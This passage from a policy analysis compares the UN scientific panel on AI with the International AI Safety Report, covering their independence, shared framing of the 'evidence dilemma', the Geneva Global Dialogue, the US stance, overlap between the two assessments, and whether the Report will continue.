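The wording also varied. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used "first" to describe the panel itself, as did UN News (2026). The news agency Xinhua did not use the word in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's most careful description of itself, which is hard to dispute, is "the only standing United Nations mechanism" for regular scientific assessment of AI.

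Guterres also called the panel "fully independent". A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues disagreed in a Tech Policy Press article that Brookings lists as *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. Both views have some support. A UN office coordinates the secretariat, nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind, but the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. The Report's dependence on the British government raises a similar question about its own independence.

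### The evidence dilemma without its first half

The UN panel cites the Report but names it only in the reference list, which has two entries for the Report, one for the website and one for the paper, and another for the first Key Update. The panel relies on the 2026 edition in at least six places, including its statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

It also borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the Report. The governance chapter credits the Report for the idea, but the executive summary uses the term without a source. The press release calls it a "crucial evidence challenge". At the launch, Bengio spoke of "what has been called an evidence dilemma", and Ressa attributed the phrase to "the scientists". Few people who first heard of the idea in July would have learned that it came from the Report.

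The Report describes both acting early and waiting as dangerous, but the UN executive summary includes only the danger of waiting. The governance chapter adds that governments may have to decide with "insufficient scientific grounding", but does not mention that a bad rule can do damage or become entrenched.

An official considering compulsory watermarks for AI-made images who had read the Report would ask whether the rule might achieve little and then be hard to repeal. The UN summary does not mention this risk. Ressa came closer to the Report when she told reporters that policy also fails "when it acts without" evidence. Guterres did not, and told governments "do not wait".

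### Facts without recommendations

Like the Report, the UN document is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and reporters pressed the co-chairs on this. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. An AFP reporter asked whether the panel would repeat the early experience of the IPCC, which described the science for years while governments did little.

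Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. The UN had therefore created two bodies, the panel for the evidence and the Global Dialogue for the politics. This separation fits his proposal in New Delhi to treat policy options as a later step.

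The panel did not keep to the separation very strictly. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that the "most urgent governance shift" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Both statements may be right, but they are policy advice. The panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists, though it has a UN secretariat and so is not the most neutral judge of this.

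### The Geneva dialogue and the American vote

The dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings, it was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions countries need to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first.

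This suits the UN panel better than the Report. The panel devotes a section to why access to AI is not enough if a country cannot test, adapt or influence the systems it uses. That subject is close to India's programme for the New Delhi summit.

The United States did not support the UN panel either. The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against and 117 countries voted in favor. In Geneva, a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. American scientists still took part in both assessments, and two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members of the UN panel.

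Brookings discussed the summer's meetings with a group of participants on 23 July, under a rule that kept their remarks anonymous. Several saw the dialogue as a qualified success, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

### Two assessments or one

Bengio is the clearest named supporter of keeping both the Report and the UN panel. In his foreword to the Report, he justified its narrower scope partly as a way to complement the panel. The panel also calls other expert assessments valuable, but considers them limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". The first two limits apply to the Report, which has fewer countries behind it and a narrower subject. The third hardly applies, since the project had published two editions, an interim report and two updates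 before the panel first met.

The division of labour makes sense because a small group of specialists can go into far more detail on cyberattacks or loss of control than 40 people who also have to cover farming and children's rights. Two bodies with different funders are also less likely to disappear together. At the launch, Guterres began by briefly mentioning the UN's finances, which suffer because member states do not always pay in full and on time.

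Nobody seems to have argued publicly, under their own name, that the two duplicate each other, though the argument is easy to make. The same scientist is at or near the top of both, both avoid recommendations, and both open with the rapid progress of AI. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that both cover jobs, biological risks and personal autonomy, among other issues. A small ministry with one AI specialist may not have time for both. One participant came fairly close to an objection, saying the UN would do best as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions instead of producing new frameworks.

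The overlap also makes agreement between the UN panel and the Report weaker evidence than it appears. The panel took its statement that safety depends on developers' goodwill from the Report, but a minister who reads it in both might count two independent findings. Agreement is stronger evidence where the panel used newer studies or where its members had different backgrounds.

On balance, the case for keeping both is stronger, mainly because the UN text is too short to replace the Report on the most dangerous risks. The UN panel could save some effort by citing the Report openly on those risks and concentrating on the rest.

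### Use in law, and no third edition announced

The Report also has some standing outside the summits and the UN. According to Brookings, the reporting rules in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. California passed the law in September 2025, so the rules must draw on the first edition. Participants also said that the project's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. The remark is anonymous and cites no particular law, and lawmakers could have found similar categories elsewhere. But if it is right, the project has influenced rules in both leading AI countries, even though the American government no longer backs it.

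The UN panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and shorter briefs before then on subjects such as child safety and the environment. The dialogue has no mandate beyond that session, although the panel's members serve until 2029.

The Report seems to have nothing comparable. By early December 2026, the project had apparently not announced a third edition, further Key Updates or a summit at which it would present them. Stephen Casper, one of the writers, mentioned a 2027 edition in a discussion in February, but this was not an official plan. By early December 2025, the team had published both of its updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* made the case for such updates, and AI progress in 2026 has strengthened it.

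The UN panel is an obvious candidate for the secretariat's long-term international host, but a merger would put the Report under a body whose membership the United States voted against and whose mandate excludes military uses. Britain's promise to provide the secretariat in the meantime keeps the staff in place but sets no date for another edition.
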